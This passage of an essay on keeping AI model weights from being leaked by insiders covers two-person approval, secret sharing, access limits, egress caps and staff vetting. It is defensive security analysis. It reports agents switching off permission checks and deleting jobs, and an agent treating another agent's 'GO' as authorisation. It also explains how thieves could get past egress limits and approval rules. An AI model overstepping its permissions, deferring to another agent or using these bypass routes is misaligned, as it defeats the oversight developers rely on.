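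A more troubling objection, from the 2013 paper, is that conformity strengthens groups that are already powerful. A criminal cartel lasts longer if its members all defer to one another. An AI company whose staff never defy its official decisions is likewise safer only if those decisions are good, which strengthens the case for whistleblowing.

In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (2016), Stuart Armstrong accepts the theory but thinks institutions often deal with the curse without anyone having to reason about it. He gives the example of a researcher whose software warns that a promising malaria drug may have side effects. The researcher should pass the drug on anyway, because later stages of development exist to catch such problems. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated activities and new technologies, and he put future AI in all three groups.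 A few laws now cover the most advanced models, but they don't provide later stages that would catch a mistaken release, and strangers can run a model the same afternoon someone posts its weights.

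## Requiring several people to approve a release

A laboratory can add a later stage of its own through multi-party authorisation, a technically enforced rule that two or more people must approve an action. Even an engineer with a buyer waiting can't start copying the AI until a colleague approves.

### A request from start to finish

Suppose an engineer at the example laboratory needs to copy the weights to a new group of machines for a test. Under a well-designed rule, the request goes through six steps:

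1. The engineer logs in, names the file, the destination and the time needed, and gives a reason.
2. The system picks an approver at random from a list of qualified people, leaving out the engineer's own team and manager.
3. The approver checks the reason against something the engineer didn't write, such as the test schedule.
4. If the approver agrees, the storage system makes the copy. Without electronic signatures from both people, it does nothing.
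5. The system records the request, the reason, both names and the outcome in a log that neither person can edit.
6. The permission expires after, say, two hours, whether or not the engineer has used it.

The approver's independent check is the easiest part to neglect. An approver who reads only the engineer's explanation is judging whether it sounds plausible. If the engineer has been deceived, they will explain the request sincerely, and the approver will believe the same false story.

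How well the rule works also depends on what the colleague approves. If approval lets the engineer handle the weights freely for two hours, someone who wants to leak them can wait for a task that requires access, get approval for it and make an extra copy. If all forty people need the weights every month or so, this version of the rule would leave the yearly risk close to the original 18%. It is safer for the colleague to approve a single copy to a specified place, and for the storage system to make that copy itself. When an engineer has to work on the weights directly, the colleague can stay and watch.

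### When staff can go around the rule

A written rule can require all six steps and still leave staff able to skip them. At about 3:15 one morning in May 2025, Pacific time, someone changed the prompt for xAI's chatbot, Grok, on the social network X. A prompt here means the standing instructions a chatbot receives before it answers anyone. Grok then began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. In a statement carried by VentureBeat's *Elon Musk’s xAI tries to explain Grok’s South African race relations freakout*, xAI said that the change broke its policies and that someone had circumvented its existing review process. The company reversed the change, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). WSVN's *A rogue employee was behind Grok’s unprompted ‘white genocide’ mentions* noted that xAI did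 not name the employee.

Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* describes an earlier incident in February, when Grok briefly censored sources that discussed Elon Musk and Donald Trump spreading misinformation. An xAI co-founder blamed an unapproved change by an employee. After the May incident, xAI promised more checks so that employees couldn't change the prompt without review. It also promised to publish Grok's prompts and have a team monitor its answers around the clock.

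Unapproved changes reached the public twice in about three months, so xAI's systems must have allowed them. If the software had required a second person's approval for every change, the employee would have had to deceive or recruit a colleague. Publishing the prompts and monitoring the answers could help people notice a bad change sooner. This is useful because the company can change a prompt back, though it can't recall leaked weights.

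The person who administers the approval software may be able to bypass technical enforcement by switching off the check or adding a false approver to the list. Any change to the approval system, including an urgent repair at night, therefore needs approval from several people too.

### Splitting the key

Requiring two signatures is the simplest case of a k-of-n rule, under which any k people from a list of n can approve something together. A laboratory might require three people out of seven, so that it can still approve a release when someone is ill, leaves the company or loses their login.

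A computer can enforce the rule by counting signatures, but its administrator might change the count. Secret sharing removes that possibility by splitting the key needed to decrypt the weights. The laboratory encrypts the weights and gives each of the n people a share of the key. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the best-known method in 1979.

The method works because two points determine a straight line. Suppose the key is 7, and any two of three people should be able to recover it. The laboratory takes a line that starts at height 7 and picks its slope at random, say 3, so that its height at distance x is 7 + 3x. The first person receives the height at distance 1, which is 10. The second receives the height at distance 2, which is 13, and the third receives the height at distance 3, which is 16. If the first and third people combine their numbers, they can work out that the line rises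 by 6 over two steps, or 3 per step. They then subtract 3 from 10 to get the key, 7.

One person alone can draw a line from their point to any starting height. With ordinary numbers, though, a share can still reveal something about the key. If everyone knows that the slope isn't negative, the person holding 10 knows that the key is at most 10. Shamir's method prevents this by keeping only the remainder after division by a prime number. With 11 as the prime, the three shares become 10, 2 and 5, and for someone who holds only the 10, every possible key from 0 to 10 fits equally well. To require three people instead of two, the laboratory uses a parabola, which takes three points to determine.

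But once enough people combine their shares, the whole key exists on some machine, and whoever controls that machine could keep it. A model in daily use also needs its weights decrypted all the time. Secret sharing is therefore better suited to weights that a company rarely uses, such as those of the retired models Anthropic has promised to keep.

### How much a second person helps

Suppose each attempt to release the weights in the example laboratory now needs one colleague's approval, and colleagues wrongly approve 30% of bad requests. Each person's yearly chance of succeeding falls from 0.5% to 0.15%, and the laboratory's yearly risk falls from about 18% to about 6% (1 − 0.9985^40).

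If the engineer may ask three colleagues in turn, all three refuse a bad request only 34% of the time (0.7^3). The other 66% of bad requests get through, which raises the yearly risk to about 12% and removes half of the benefit. An engineer who could choose whom to ask would do better still by starting with the most trusting colleague, so the requester must not choose the approver. The system must also record refusals, because an engineer who can cancel a refused request and submit it again the next day has just as many tries.

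| Rule | Bad requests that get through | Yearly risk |
|---|---|---|
| No approval needed | 100% | 18% |
| One colleague, chosen by the system | 30% | 6% |
| Any one of three colleagues, asked in turn | 66% | 12% |
| Two colleagues, who must both agree | 9% | 2% |

The last row assumes that the two colleagues judge independently, and none of the figures accounts for insiders who plan a release together. If the forty people decide independently, the chance that at least two of them would decide to release the model in the same year is about 1.7%. Those two would still have to find each other, and if the system chose at random from the other thirty-nine people, only one request in 39 would go to the accomplice. Random selection therefore helps against conspiracies as well as against trusting colleagues.

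Conspiracies are more common than this might suggest, because people recruit and persuade one another. In a 2014 guide to insider threats for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, the nuclear security researchers Matthew Bunn and Scott Sagan cite a database in which conspiracies of insiders made up about 10% of the crimes examined. They also describe the 2004 robbery of the Northern Bank in Northern Ireland, where the vault opened only if two managers worked together. The thieves therefore took the families of two managers hostage, and they left with £26 million. A laboratory could make such a plan harder to carry out by requiring approvers in different cities and a wait of a day or two, which would give more people time to notice that something was wrong.

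### What AI developers do

In July 2023, Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* recommended that nobody have permanent access to an AI company's most critical systems. Staff would instead ask a coworker for temporary access and give a business reason. Anthropic pointed out that large technology companies already worked this way, and thought young AI labs had the resources to do so too.

By May 2025, Anthropic had automated a rule of this kind for access to its model weights. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that an employee who needs access must log in with a physical security key, write a justification and get a second person's authorisation at the time of the request. The permission then expires automatically. Anthropic valued the rule partly because it makes an outsider who takes over one employee's account less likely to reach the weights. Anthropic didn't specify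 who chooses the second person.

Anthropic acknowledged that it still had to reduce the number of "exceptions and bypasses" to its controls. Its security standard also covered only "basic" insiders, meaning people with no access to the systems that process weights. It excluded "sophisticated" insiders, meaning anyone who had such access or could request it. All forty people in the example laboratory would therefore be excluded, although they are the people an approval rule most directly restrains.

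In August 2026, Anthropic said it had cut the number of accounts with standing access, which suggests that some accounts had remained outside the 2023 ideal. The company has redacted parts of its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, partly to avoid telling attackers too much about its current protections. All full-time employees can read the complete version, so the redactions hide little from an insider.

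OpenAI described a similar arrangement in 2024, in an account of how it secures its research computers. Access to storage containing model weights required approval from more than one party, and permissions expired unless someone renewed them. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati et al., 2026), a draft standard for protecting AI models from the most capable states, goes further. It calls for two people to authorise critical operations on the most sensitive models, and for people in the most secure areas to work in pairs. The draft thanks OpenAI's head of security and Anthropic's deputy head of security for contributing, but their contributions do not commit either company to adopting it.

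These accounts describe who must approve what. They don't include how often an approver at any of the companies refuses a request, or how often one should have, so there is no real figure to replace the assumed 30%.

### Nuclear weapons, the internet's master key and the NSA

The two-person rule for nuclear weapons is the oldest of the well-known precedents. It forbids anyone from being alone with a weapon or with certain critical equipment. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, calls the rule routine and adds that the Russian forces guarding nuclear weapons use a three-person rule. No insider is publicly known to have stolen a complete nuclear weapon. The rule probably helped prevent this, as did the fences, the armed guards and the locks on the weapons themselves. Somebody would also notice a missing warhead, whereas a thief can copy a model's weights and leave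 the original in place.

A closer precedent for protecting digital files is the master key of the internet's naming system. The key lets computers check that the address they receive for a website is genuine. ICANN, which coordinates the system, has used the key in formal ceremonies since 2010, normally four times a year, at one of two secure sites. Each site has seven volunteers from outside ICANN, and at least three of them must take part to unlock the device that holds the key. ICANN broadcasts the ceremonies online, and nobody is known to have misused the key.

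The arrangement has needed some flexibility. In February 2020, a broken lock on a safe delayed a ceremony by a few days. Two months later, the pandemic kept the volunteers at home, so some of them sent their deposit-box keys to ICANN's staff and followed the ceremony remotely. The staff prepared enough signatures to last nine months instead of the usual three, so they wouldn't have to repeat the exception soon. A developer could copy this approach for retired models, but hardly for a model its engineers need every day.

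The US National Security Agency (NSA) had to impose its two-person rule on a large working organisation. Between August 2012 and May 2013, the contractor Edward Snowden copied about 1.5 million classified and sensitive documents. According to Simeone's *NSA Chief*, the agency then had roughly 1,000 system administrators with access to top-secret information. In June 2013 its director, Keith Alexander, told Congress that he was considering requiring two people to be present whenever anyone accessed highly sensitive data. Democracy Now!'s *NSA Chief* (2013) reported that by July he was describing a "two-man rule" for administrators.

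The agency took much longer to put the rule into practice. In June 2015 it told Congress that it had completed 34 of 40 security measures prompted by the leak. A year later, auditors for the Department of Defense Inspector General visited four sites to check some of the measures, including two-person control of data centres and machine rooms. They found that the agency had only partly implemented two-person control, and they saw unlocked server racks at three of the sites. The agency had also failed to reduce the number of people with privileged access.

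In 2018 the NSA's inspector general found that the agency still hadn't properly implemented the rule, as Nextgov's *NSA Hasn’t Implemented Post-Snowden Security Fixes, Audit Finds* (2018) reported. The inspector general's office still listed the problem as unresolved in its report for the six months to March 2022, nearly nine years after Alexander announced the rule.

These audits show that a spy agency failed for years to apply the rule everywhere, despite a recent disaster, an order from its director and repeated inspections. An AI company that announces such a rule may face the same difficulty, especially while it is adding new data centres every few months. The audits don't show whether the rule has prevented any leaks.

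### Approving without looking

Even where the technology works, approvers can stop paying attention. If each of the forty people in the example laboratory makes 50 proper requests a year, the laboratory handles 2,000 a year. It can expect one bad request about every five years, or one in 10,000. An approver who handles 50 requests a year could expect to see a bad one every 200 years, and would learn that approving requests is always right and that refusing them annoys people.

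Guards at the Y-12 nuclear weapons complex in Tennessee seem to have similarly learned to assume that their alarms were false. In 2012 an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters got through four layers of fences and set off several detectors, but nobody came for some time. Bunn and Sagan report that a new detection system had been producing ten times as many false alarms as the old one, and that the cameras for checking them had been broken for months.

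The best remedy is to ask people for fewer approvals. If staff can run the model through an interface that never gives them the model file, only unusual work should need a request. Bunn and Sagan advise organisations to regularly find and abolish security rules that achieve little, because staff who meet senseless rules start to ignore useful ones too. A laboratory can also occasionally send approvers test requests that they ought to refuse, to give them a reason to check each request.

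An AI model can also reduce the load by doing routine checks. Anthropic uses Claude to help review routine code changes, mainly in less sensitive files, but requires additional human or team review for some changes to the code that protects its weights. A model would be a poor approver of its own release or a similar model's, given that one of OpenAI's agents treated another's "GO" as authorisation in the Hugging Face incident.

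### Friends and superiors

People in a laboratory know each other, and refusing a friend's request can feel like accusing them. Bunn and Sagan list friendship, union solidarity and family ties among the motives that can lead staff to bend security rules. If friends approved 90% of each other's bad requests, the example laboratory's yearly risk would be about 17%, barely lower than with no rule.

Picking approvers at random from other teams makes friendship less likely to influence their decisions, though it can't rule this out in a small company. The laboratory can also make refusing less awkward by forbidding approval without a matching entry in the test schedule. An approver can then point to a missing entry without suggesting that a colleague is lying.

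Rank is harder to deal with. A junior engineer who receives an urgent request from a director may worry more about delaying the director than about protecting the weights. Alexander's proposal for the NSA called for two people of comparable authority and experience, according to Dark Reading's *NSA Tests IT Access Control Restrictions*. Experience matters because an approver who doesn't understand a command can't judge whether it matches the stated reason. To deal with rank, a laboratory could send a director's requests to someone of similar seniority in another department, whose pay and promotion the director doesn't control. This helps little when the request comes from the chief executive, because no one else in the company has equal rank.

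### Emergencies

Every approval system needs some provision for emergencies, such as a fire in the data centre while the approver is asleep. But an override that anyone can use in an emergency also lets one person act alone, and staff soon learn when it is available. Bunn visited a Russian nuclear institute where two radiation detectors stood in front of a vault of weapons-grade material. On Thursdays, emissions from the building next door set off the more sensitive one, so the staff switched it off, and every insider would have known that Thursday was the day to attempt a theft.

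Most emergencies at an AI laboratory call for stopping something, such as shutting down a model or cutting off its network connection. One person can safely be allowed to do this alone, because colleagues can undo it later. Copying the weights out is seldom urgent, particularly if the laboratory keeps a protected backup elsewhere, so an emergency override can exclude it. If the laboratory does need an override that weakens containment, it can require a second person from a separate on-call list, alert several others at once and have someone review every use the next day. Frequent use of the override would suggest that the normal procedure is too slow.

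### Can more approvers make a laboratory less safe?

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that adding guards could make the sites less secure, for three reasons that are also relevant to approval rules.

One problem with adding guards is that any new guard might be an insider threat. In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan explains this with Sagan's comparison to aircraft engines. A spare engine helps if another stops, but it could also catch fire and bring down the plane. Sagan called this a common-mode error, a fault that makes all the parts fail together.

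Unlike an armed guard, who can do harm alone, an approver can't release anything without a requester, so requiring three signatures instead of two gives nobody new power to release the model. Putting more names on the list of possible approvers does add risk, because each is another person whom someone could bribe or deceive. Even with a short list, the requester and all the approvers could make the same mistake, for instance if they rely on the same model to explain what a command does.

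Sagan's next concern was social shirking, in which people do less because they expect others to do it. Suppose the example laboratory replaces its one approver with two, and each checks less carefully because they expect the other to notice any problem. If each now approves 55% of bad requests, the pair lets through 0.55 × 0.55, or about 30%, the same share as one careful approver but with twice the work. The laboratory can reduce shirking by hiding each approver's decision from the other until both have decided, and by giving them different questions, such as whether the test is real and whether the destination is secure.

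The remaining danger is overcompensation, which means taking bigger risks because a safeguard makes them feel acceptable. Managers who trust the approval rule might let 100 people request the weights instead of 40. With one approver who wrongly agrees 30% of the time, the yearly risk would then rise from 6% to 14%, undoing most of the reduction from the laboratory's original 18%.

Bunn, replying to Sagan in 2004, showed that the estimated strength of these effects depends heavily on the assumed numbers. In Sagan's model of shirking, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness. If the guards otherwise work independently, protection peaks at 84% with two guards and falls to zero with six. Bunn changed only the form of the penalty, so that each new guard cut everyone's effectiveness by 15% of its current level. Protection then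 rises to about 92% with five guards and declines slowly after that. With a 5% penalty, it climbs to nearly 100% and stays there well beyond fifteen guards. Bunn thought this kind of penalty more plausible because many sites employ large guard forces, and their managers evidently don't believe that individual effectiveness falls to nothing.

A later computer simulation by Ghaffarzadegan (2008) partly supported Sagan. In it, infiltrators could make a growing guard force less effective, and shirking made this worse. Overcompensation didn't cause a decline by itself but left the system more exposed to infiltrators. The simulation used no data on real guards, so it shows what follows from Sagan's assumptions but doesn't test whether they are true.

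Bunn wanted to settle the question with exercises that pit mock attackers against guard forces of different sizes. A laboratory can run such tests more easily than a nuclear plant, by planting bad requests and counting how many get through. If approvers let 12 of 40 through, the true rate is probably between about 17% and 47%. That range is wide, but the laboratory could still conclude that its approvers were missing more than a few bad requests. It could then try two approvers, or a shorter list, and repeat the test.

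The tests have to surprise the approvers. Before 2003, the contractor guarding Y-12 earned excellent scores and $2.2 million in bonuses for its performance in mock attacks. An investigation later found that its managers had been telling guards up to three weeks ahead which buildings the attackers would target. Whoever plants the test requests should therefore work outside the approvers' chain of command and have nothing to gain from a good score.

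## Limiting who can reach the model and how fast it can be copied

Developers can limit the damage from a bad request that an approver misses by letting each person reach only part of the system, and by slowing transfers so that a copy of the weights would take weeks to leave the network. But each of the controls below stops only some insiders.

### Fewer people, for less time

Least privilege means giving each person only the access their current task requires. At the example laboratory, a manager could check how each of the forty people who can copy the weights has used that access in the past month. People who test the model's answers need to run the model but not to read the weights file, and those who repair the storage machines can restart them without the key that decrypts their contents. If the review leaves ten people on the list, the yearly risk of a release falls from 18% to about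 5%, because the other thirty can no longer copy the weights, either by choice or because someone tricked them.

Reviewing who has access to the model doesn't guard against the people who keep it. RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts for its study of how to protect model weights, and they disagreed about how few people should have access. Some insisted that the weights can't be secure unless the number falls to roughly the low tens. Others thought such a cut was unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified.

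Access that expires limits how long each person on the list can reach the weights. If an engineer at the example laboratory needs them 50 times a year, for two hours each time, the engineer has access for 100 of the year's 8,760 hours, or about 1%. This helps most against intruders with stolen logins and against permissions that nobody withdrew when an employee changed teams. It may also stop someone whose anger lasts only an evening. It does little against a patient insider, who can wait for the next legitimate task. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that users of its most powerful cloud accounts have to log in again every hour.

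AI agents need the same limits, because an agent often works with the permissions of whoever started it. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's next such report, describes an employee who gave an agent an open-ended task on a group of machines with very sensitive resources. Old instructions caused the agent to start other agents with permission checks switched off, and one of these deleted many other jobs. Anthropic believes this agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm it. The agents probably didn't need all of the employee's access, even if the employee did.

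A developer can also divide its staff and machines into compartments, so that access to one doesn't give access to the others. Suppose the example laboratory had four contained models and assigned ten people to each, instead of letting all forty reach all four. The chance that someone releases a model in a given year would still be 18%, because forty people could each release one. But the chance that the most dangerous model is released would be only 5%, and a leaker would get one model instead of four.

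### Running a model without holding it

An interface that lets people run the model without giving them the file prevents most insiders from copying it, and the company can end anyone's use of the model by cancelling their login.

In April 2026, according to ai.rud.is, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform and obtained an API key, which is a password that lets software use a model. The key worked for several models, including Mythos Preview, for roughly two weeks. Anthropic shut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it. The contractors never reached any weights, but if they had copied them, shutting off access would have been too late.

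An insider who can only use a model can still try distillation, which means training another model to imitate its answers. Anthropic counts an attempt as successful if it collects about 10,000 transcripts or more and produces a real improvement in high-risk skills such as hacking. The new model could have some of the original's dangerous abilities and none of its safeguards. RAND therefore recommends limiting how many requests anyone can make with one login.

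On an ordinary server, the weights sit unencrypted in memory while the model is working, so an administrator with full control of the machine can read them. Encrypted processing, usually called confidential computing, is meant to prevent this. The weights arrive encrypted, and the chip decrypts them only inside a protected area that the rest of the machine can't read. The chip receives the key only after proving, with an identity its manufacturer built in, that it is running approved software, so if an administrator alters the software to make an extra copy, the chip doesn't receive the key.

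This protects against administrators, including those at a cloud company that hosts the model, but not against whoever decides which software counts as approved. That decision therefore needs several people's agreement.

RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the right next step, although it wasn't ready for production use in mid-2024. In March 2026, Thiergart and colleagues still found gaps. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips depend partly on the server's main processor to keep the machine's other software out, and the commercial products don't claim to withstand a physical attack. Someone might also combine several permitted operations, each harmless alone, to leak the weights. New protections have to be in a chip's design years before it goes on sale, so AI companies need to request them well in advance.

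### Isolated networks and egress limits

An isolated network has no connection to the outside world, so an engineer in a hurry can't give an agent internet access by changing a setting, and nobody can upload the weights to a private account. Isolation works well against careless staff and against anyone trying to steal the weights remotely.

It works less well against a person in the room with a portable drive. An honest employee who is deceived can also break the isolation. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full control of a device, so the employee might only have to plug in a cable received as a gift. Stricter plans therefore ban personal devices near the machines.

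A company can't isolate a model that customers use online, but it can block all outgoing traffic except connections on an approved list. Anthropic made this the default for its computing clusters in 2026.

An egress limit slows the traffic that does leave a protected network by capping how much data can leave in a given time. This works because model weights are far larger than text. The example laboratory's weights take up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. Copying them out would take about 27 minutes at 10 gigabits per second, a normal speed inside a data centre, and about 18.5 days at 10 megabits per second. The slower connection could still carry some 200,000 words of text per second, far more than the staff could read.

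A thief could copy the weights faster by compressing them first. Storing each number in 4 bits instead of 16 cuts the file to a quarter of its size, but lowers the model's quality somewhat.

| Egress limit | Full file (2 terabytes) | Compressed file (500 gigabytes) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 27 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 67 minutes |
| 100 megabits per second | 1.9 days | 11 hours |
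| 10 megabits per second | 18.5 days | 4.6 days |

To compress the weights, though, the thief needs to run a program that can read them. This is much harder if the laboratory allows only approved software on the machines that hold the weights.

RAND's experts argued heatedly about egress limits. Some considered them an extremely useful defence that would barely affect legitimate work, while others thought they would fail and severely harm that work. Both groups could be right about different systems. A model that only a few hundred employees use sends out very little text. But a public service that sent 100 million people 2,000 words each per day would send out about 1.2 terabytes of text daily, so a limit loose enough for its customers would also let the example laboratory's weights out in less than two days.

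*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) offers a partial solution. Text compresses much better than weights do, so a developer that compresses its text before sending it can set a lower limit without delaying its customers. The paper also suggests keeping the most capable model behind a weaker one, which would write the full replies and ask the stronger model only short questions. The stronger model would answer in a strictly limited number of bits. This resembles Yampolskiy's multiple-choice channel, except that another AI asks the questions.

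A thief might also disguise pieces of the weights as ordinary replies. To make this harder, *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends requiring every message that leaves the server to match an incoming request. An insider would then need someone outside to keep sending requests from accounts that the company could check and close.

### Why someone has to be watching

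With an egress limit of 10 megabits per second, a thief needs 18.5 days to copy the weights instead of 27 minutes. The delay helps only if the company notices the copying and stops it in that time.

Companies don't always notice a breach quickly. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's own monitoring raised an alarm six to eight days after its models had broken in. If the example laboratory took eight days to notice someone copying its weights at 10 megabits per second, the thief would have about 43% of the file, and staff could still cut the connection before the copy was complete. If the thief had compressed the file first, the copy would have finished more than three days before the alarm.

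A cautious thief could use only a tenth of the permitted speed to make the traffic look normal. Copying the full file would then take about six months, which is a long time to avoid attention, and the laboratory might have a better model by then.

Anthropic introduced egress limits in May 2025, calling them "preliminary". Its systems look for unusual use of bandwidth and can block suspicious traffic. The company expected the limits to become low enough that it would probably catch a thief, even one who had taken over much of its network, before the copying finished. It also found that setting the limits forced it to learn what data was leaving its systems. By February 2026, the company was describing the controls modestly, as making large thefts slower and easier to detect. Neither account gives the speed the limits allow, so outsiders can't work out how many days Anthropic would have to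 catch a thief.

An insider who administers the network may be able to raise the limit. Thiergart and colleagues therefore want hardware to enforce it, so that no software setting can make the connection carry more data. They describe this as a hard cap that holds even if every alarm fails. It depends on the model being much larger than the data it legitimately sends out, and they say that a developer needs other controls where this isn't so. A model small enough to fit on a phone would get little protection. The limit would also do little against distillation, because 10,000 transcripts of 50 kilobytes each would leave in about seven minutes, even at 10 megabits per second.

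### RAND's five security levels

No developer can introduce all of these controls at once. In a 2024 study, RAND sorted them into five security levels, each defined by the attackers it should stop. Each level includes all the protections from the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the controls that affect insiders |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Least privilege, and a log of who has had access |
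| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, and a check on every copy in the network |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Fewer people with access, interfaces that resist copying, and approval by several people |
| 4 | Most operations by leading state hackers | Egress limits in hardware, confidential computing, and no personal devices near the weights |
| 5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | A completely isolated network, and supervision of everyone who enters |

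The levels cover insiders only from level 3 upwards. RAND called insiders one of the biggest risks for a system at level 2, so a company could follow every recommendation up to that level and still lose its weights to an employee.

The higher levels also require more independent layers of security: two at level 3, four at level 4 and eight at level 5. The example laboratory shows why independence matters. Cutting the access list to ten people lowers the yearly risk to 5%. An approval rule that lets through 30% of bad requests lowers it to 1.5%. If staff then notice and stop four out of five slow copies, it falls to 0.3%. But if one of the ten maintains the access list, the approval software and the egress limit, that person can switch off all three. The chance that they will decide to do so is 0.5%, which is higher than the 0.3% calculated for the three controls together.

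RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)*, published on 25 August 2026, lists 262 controls against 31 attack routes that RAND considers highly feasible. RAND adapted the controls from the US government's standard catalogue of security measures and designed them so that a company could introduce them in stages within six to twelve months. If that timetable is right, a developer that started in the autumn of 2026 could have serious protection against insiders by the end of 2027. But it is an estimate, and the NSA's experience with its two-person rule suggests that some controls will take much longer to apply everywhere.

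RAND thought in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve level 5. Thiergart and colleagues have drafted a standard intended to let developers reach it by 2028 or 2029. They assume an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. Their design keeps the weights in "weight enclaves", each a small isolated network in a single building. The enclaves sit inside a larger company network that also has no outside connection.

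Several parts of the design restrict the staff. Every job has one of five sensitivity levels, based on how close it comes to the weights, and only people at the highest level may enter the protected areas without an escort. Nobody can write and run a quick program inside an enclave, because all code must first pass tests and receive an electronic signature. An engineer therefore couldn't type a copy command during an ordinary task, and would have to hide harmful code from the testers to get it into the enclave.

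### What the companies say they can withstand

Anthropic has been fairly open about the insiders it can't stop. Its policy originally required its current security standard to withstand all insiders except highly sophisticated ones working for a state. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic changed a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders. It put the standard into effect for the first time that same month.

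Anthropic's definition of "sophisticated" depends entirely on access to the systems that process the weights, so an engineer with that access counts even if they have no talent for deception. Anthropic's models also run on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds, so the definition, read literally, could include some of those companies' employees.

The August 2026 risk report kept this exclusion, according to ai.rud.is. Anthropic said that no leading developer, itself included, could yet withstand sophisticated insiders and the most capable states. It expected the problem to get harder because new computing capacity comes from suppliers whose security varies, and because stealing the weights becomes more attractive as developers close off easier ways of copying a model's abilities. Anthropic listed ten main controls, including egress limits, and redacted its caveats on six of them.

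OpenAI's difficulties have become public mainly through its staff. In November 2026, The Indian Express carried a Reuters investigation based on five people familiar with the company's practices. They said that OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, and that anyone with access to the code could see details of many projects unrelated to their own work. The repository's size and disorder may once have deterred thieves, but an AI agent can now search it for them. OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict controls, and that the shared one doesn't contain model weights.

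If OpenAI's reply is accurate, the investigation is evidence that the company compartmentalises its knowledge poorly, not that its ordinary engineers could release a model. Outsiders can exploit that weakness as well as staff. In 2023, a hacker took details of GPT-4 from OpenAI. The company said the hacker had reached only discussion channels open to all its employees, so those channels evidently contained the details. In July 2026, three researchers from the security company Hacktron AI used one of Anthropic's models to break into several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts, and got from there into the shared repository.

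An internal AI assistant can also reveal information that a company has restricted to certain employees. According to a court filing, the engineer charged with bugging an OpenAI conference room had used an internal AI tool to find out which executives were likely to meet Saudi ministers. Such a tool should search only documents its user is allowed to read.

The methods and design know-how that make AI systems better are harder to contain than model weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), points out that an employee can pass on an important idea in a short conversation or a few lines of code, which no egress limit will detect. The report identifies 44 attack routes and proposes five levels of protection. Its central principle is to divide the knowledge into compartments, but the first two levels mostly extend ordinary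 security practice, and formal compartments begin at the third. A leaked idea may help others build a similar model with no containment, even if the original model is never released.

### The cost in research speed

Some of these controls take very little staff time. If everyone at the forty-person example laboratory waits ten minutes for access 50 times a year, each person loses about one working day. Interfaces may save time, because staff who never handle the weights don't have to ask for them.

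Catching up on years of neglected security takes far more resources. Beginning in April 2026, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers and some of its researchers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused work on most new features. Most of the teams had met their targets by early summer. The company kept launching models during the effort, and Fable 5 had reached hundreds of millions of people by 12 June. At OpenAI, an executive moved a quarter of the production engineers to security in August, according to one of Reuters' sources.

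Strict isolation would slow research. Scientists often learn by trial and error, which is difficult if every program that touches the weights must first be tested and signed. Thiergart and colleagues let experiments that don't need the weights run outside the enclaves, under looser rules. They offer no similar exemption for training a model across several sites. Their limits would require staff to carry encrypted drives between the buildings, and they concede in the draft that this kind of training may prove infeasible.

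Compartments also hinder research, because researchers can't build on ideas they aren't allowed to see. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that the top two levels of protection for research insights could restrict remote work, travel and communication. AI companies recruit from universities, where people discuss their work freely, so some of the best recruits might go elsewhere. The experts RAND consulted in 2024 disagreed most about measures of this sort, both on how much they would help and how much they would cost.

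A developer can limit delays by reserving the strictest rules for the models and ideas that would do the most harm if they got out. It will still face some delay that its competitors may not. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that the leading companies "can't sacrifice velocity for security" when competition is so tense. In *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue that the US government should therefore treat the companies' security as a national responsibility rather than a business decision. A common requirement would slow American rivals down together, though it wouldn't bind their competitors abroad.

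## Vetting and monitoring staff without silencing them

A developer can shorten its access list, but some people must stay on it. Vetting and monitoring are meant to make those people less likely to misuse their access, which in the example laboratory means lowering each person's 0.5% risk. But an employee who plans to steal a model may behave like a colleague who plans to report a dangerous one. Both may read files outside their own project and talk to people outside the company, so clumsy monitoring can silence staff who would have given a warning.

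### Before the first day

The US government has been deciding whom to trust with secrets for much longer than AI companies have. *Security Clearance Guidelines in Brief*, by Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues, lists the 13 subjects that officials consider before granting a security clearance. They include foreign influence, debt, drug use, criminal conduct and past mishandling of protected information. No single problem automatically disqualifies an applicant. A debt counts for less if it came from a medical emergency and the applicant is repaying it, and a foreign contact counts for less if the applicant reported it. Any doubt that remains counts against the applicant.

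An AI developer could borrow much of this. Hidden debts and unreported contacts can point to a risk of theft for money or foreign recruitment, but they do little to identify an engineer who comes to believe, three years into the job, that the model is suffering. Asking candidates for their views on AI wouldn't help much either. Someone planning to release the AI would lie, and the company might turn away honest people whose worries about AI make them good at safety work.

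Bunn and Sagan warned organisations not to expect background checks to solve the insider problem. Edward Snowden had a security clearance. Linwei Ding had worked at Google for about three years before his first upload. Coercion can also turn a loyal employee into an insider threat overnight, as it did with the two bank managers in Northern Ireland.

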